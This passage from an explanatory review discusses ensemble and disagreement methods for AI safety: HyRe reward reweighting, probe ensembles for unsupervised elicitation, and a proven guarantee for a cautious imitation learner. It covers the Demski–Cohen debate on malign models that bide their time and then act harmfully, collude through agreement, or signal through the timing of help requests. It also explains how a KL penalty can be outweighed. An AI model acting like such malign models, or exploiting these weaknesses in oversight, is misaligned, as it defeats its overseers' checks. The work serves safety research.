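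The gains on real preference data were modest. On RewardBench, a collection of tests in which a reward model picks the better of two responses, a model with two billion parameters scored 88.4% and an equal average of the new heads scored 87.1%. HyRe scored 86.5% with one label per dataset, 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten. Weights chosen using the test answers reached 93.1%, so some mixture of the heads was considerably better than the one HyRe chose with ten labels.

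Comparing two standards for a good response, helpfulness and harmlessness, shows more clearly what happens when the heads lack the right hypothesis. The table gives accuracy at predicting which response people judged better by each standard.

| Reward model | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| Equal average of heads | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| HyRe, helpfulness labels | 68.4% | 51.2% |
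| HyRe, harmlessness labels | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned for helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned for harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |

Reweighting for harmlessness gained about seven points over the equal average, while fine-tuning gained more than 22. Fine-tuning's far larger number of labels explains some of the difference, but probably no mixture of the heads came close to the harmlessness standard. HyRe also did not improve on the equal average on four other datasets, where the target data differed from the training data in less personal ways. Lee and colleagues suggest that the behaviour those datasets required was outside the heads' range. Adding more heads of the same kind may not help much, since most of the improvement in their tests came from increasing the number of heads from 5 to 25, and going beyond about 50 added little.

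### When nobody can label the target task

HyRe needs someone to label target examples, but for some tasks people may be unable to judge the answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies how to get accurate judgements from a language model in this situation. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, hoped that an ensemble would help, because a search for several prominent features in the model's activations might find the right one even if the most prominent is wrong.

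As in contrast-consistent search, they paired each claim with a yes and a no and took the difference between the model's internal activations. A probe is a linear classifier that turns this difference into a truth score. Their ensembles contained 128 or 256 probes. Some used random directions, and others used principal components, the orthogonal directions along which the differences varied most.

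They weighted the probes in two ways. Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half the examples. The second method resembles HyRe but takes its labels from an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. It weights each probe based on how often the probe scores a true comparison above a false one, and a perfect probe gets about 148 times the weight of one that performs at chance.

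In one experiment, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. When the researchers added a sentence saying that a professor favoured one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Altering one solution's punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and altering its tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion had more effect because it was more salient to the model.

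The probes also tended to find the most salient feature when the prompt explicitly specified another. With prompts about whether political statements were factually correct, the answers from every method except the ensembles of principal components matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. With prompts about whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, the answers from every probe method, including these ensembles, matched toxicity at least about as well as explicitness. The ensembles of random probes failed on both tasks.

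These results suggest that an ensemble can contain useful directions and still combine them badly. If most probes respond mainly to toxicity, consensus weighting turns the remaining probes to agree with toxicity too. Labels from an easy task can't correct this unless the task separates the competing features. For example, a comparison of two numbers involves no professor and no political leaning, so it can't show whether a probe would respond to either one.

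The ensembles also did not reliably recognise questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements. The scores should have varied widely on the maths and stayed near the middle on the politics. They measured the share of the total variance that came from the maths, which would be 50% if the two kinds of claim had identical scores. No method that lacked labels for the target task reached 60%. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the study, reports that one prompting method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

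### A guarantee for acting on agreement

Another reason some researchers want to rely on agreement is their worry that training might produce a "malign" model, one that predicts well for a long time while pursuing an aim of its own and then gives a harmful answer at a critical moment. Suppose a system acts only when all its models agree and otherwise asks a person. If one model is always right and benign, a malign model can't get a harmful answer accepted, because the two models would disagree and the system would ask a person.

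Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a guarantee of this kind for a program that imitates a person. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far. The program works as follows:

1. Start with a list of possible policies for the person, each with a prior weight, and update the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the person acts.
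2. Rank the policies by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept policy gives it.
4. Use the leftover probability to ask the person to choose.

Suppose one kept policy gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The program then goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2.

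The main assumption is that the person's true policy is on the list. If its prior weight is w, then

P(the program always keeps the true policy) ≥ 1 − α/w.

If w is one in a million and α is one in a hundred million, for example, the program keeps the true policy with probability at least 99%. The reciprocal of the true policy's current weight starts at 1/w, and its expected value never rises when the true policy generates the person's actions. The program can drop the true policy only if this reciprocal exceeds 1/α. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a (1/w)/(1/α) = α/w chance of ever getting that high.

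Cohen and colleagues also prove that requests for help become rare. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, and there are A possible actions, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most A(24/w + 12)/α³. They also show that if the person would have been very unlikely to cause some event, the program is unlikely to cause it too, as long as the program keeps the true policy. This result assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way whether the person or the program chose it. Unlike earlier results, these hold even if the environment can't restart after a mistake.

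In their toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three demanding clients, with 531,441 possible policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the program asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. If all the policies start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of the cubes is about 2 × 10^50, which is useless as a practical forecast. The example is better evidence that a large number of hypotheses need not require an unmanageable number of labels.

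The rate of learning depends on how the policies disagree. Cohen and colleagues point out that if half the policies confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation can nearly double the true policy's weight. If a single, different policy disagrees with the true one at each step, the true policy's weight increases only slightly each time.

The theorem does not show that a small ensemble is enough. Suppose all 1,048,575 subset rules start with equal weight and we want to keep the right one with 99% probability. The theorem then requires an α one hundredth the size of each rule's weight, so the program initially keeps every rule. It drops rules only as labels eliminate them. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the central assumption is infeasible in many settings, because any computer model of a person will differ from the real one. They acknowledge, too, that they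 can't offer general guidance on choosing α.

### Demski and Cohen on how many models this takes

Cohen announced the theorem in a February 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where he warned that eliminating malign models might not be easy in practice. The alignment researcher Abram Demski replied that May in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. He accepted the basic argument but thought that applying it to neural networks would require a very large number of networks.

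Demski estimated that if one training run in ten produces a safe model, around ten runs would give a high chance of including one, and that if only one in 10,000 does, it would take around 10,000 runs. These figures are slightly optimistic, since the chance would be about 65%. Reaching 99% would take 44 runs in the first case and about 46,000 in the second.

Demski's more serious objection was that the runs are probably not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a training method produces a benign model in one run out of ten, and a 50% chance that it never does. Even a million runs then can't raise the chance of getting at least one benign model above 50%. The 160 collage networks that all relied on the handwritten digit show how uniform the results of repeated training can be.

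He also doubted that any realistic model would stay among the best. In the comments on the post, he imagined a system learning to imitate Sally, who has unrelated opinions about flowers, butter and many other things. A benign model, Ted, happens to be right about flowers, and a malign one, Jerry, about butter. When butter becomes important in Sally's life, Ted loses so much weight that the system drops it. If only malign models are left, they can agree on a harmful answer. Ted could fall behind quickly. If Jerry gives Sally's actual choice a probability of 0.9 each time and Ted gives it 0.5, Jerry's weight grows by a factor of about 127,000 relative to Ted's after twenty choices.

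Cohen replied that an idealised search for the single best hypothesis must compare many candidates anyway, so keeping the runners-up takes little extra work. Demski agreed, but said that deep learning follows a gradient with one model at a time, and that earlier versions of that model would be too similar to the final one to provide a useful check.

Cohen argued, in discussing Sally, that a generally intelligent system can generate new hypotheses over time. If one hypothesis explains her relationship to butter and another explains her relationship to flowers, the system can easily make a third that combines them. Cohen also expected each piece of knowledge to have benign and malign versions, so what matters is their relative weight. Demski said he hadn't thought about it this way before and wasn't yet sure what he thought.

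Cohen's suggestion is a good answer to the counting problem. Forty independent facts about Sally have about 1.1 trillion combinations, but nobody needs to prepare them all in advance. When events show that Jerry is right about butter, the system can add that fact to Ted. This requires extracting Jerry's knowledge of butter without also copying Jerry's aims, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably with neural networks.

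Cohen acknowledged the practical gap. He thought the theorem reduces the problem to "diverse-model-extraction from a neural network", and he pointed to MIRI's 2016 work on a related problem, inductive ambiguity identification. He thought the best place to look for a practical method was near the best theoretical one. Demski agreed that theory needn't wait for a neural-network version, but said people he knew had thought hard about the approach and concluded it was fruitless.

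Demski's main worry was that malign models could still choose when the system asks for help, and might use the timing to influence the outside world. Cohen replied that a model loses its place in the ensemble once it makes a deliberate error, so it can send very little information this way. In his last comment, Demski promised to return to the discussion.

Another commenter, SoerenMind, proposed drawing a hundred hypotheses from the weighted list and searching for inputs on which they disagree. This requires only that at least one of the hundred be safe on each input, rather than that a single model be safe on every input. Ted and Jerry illustrate the benefit if we treat both as honest but incomplete. The system asks for help about both butter and flowers and makes no mistake on either. But if it discards Ted for being wrong about butter, it loses the only model that was right about flowers.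 An ensemble of partly correct models should therefore be slow to eliminate members.

### Later work on cautious imitation

A common way to restrain an AI system trained by reinforcement learning is to penalise it for departing from the behaviour of a trusted base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows in theory that this penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced system when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person's behaviour. The paper also reports evidence from a fine-tuned language model that the problem may matter in practice.

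Averaging hypotheses can weaken such a penalty. Suppose the base model gives a weight of 1/1,000 to a hypothesis under which the person would certainly take a dangerous action. The base model then gives that action a probability of at least 1/1,000, so the usual penalty for taking it is at most ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9. A system that expects a large enough reward will take the action despite the penalty. If the system instead uses the lowest probability from any hypothesis it treats as plausible, one hypothesis that rules the action out is enough to block it. The paper's proposed alternative follows the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

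In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced program trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including arguments about malign hypotheses and deceptive models, and explain why they think these arguments are mistaken. If they are right, there is less need for an ensemble large enough to outvote or block a malign member. Redundant features would still cause problems, because the networks that misread the shifted collages did so without having any aims of their own.
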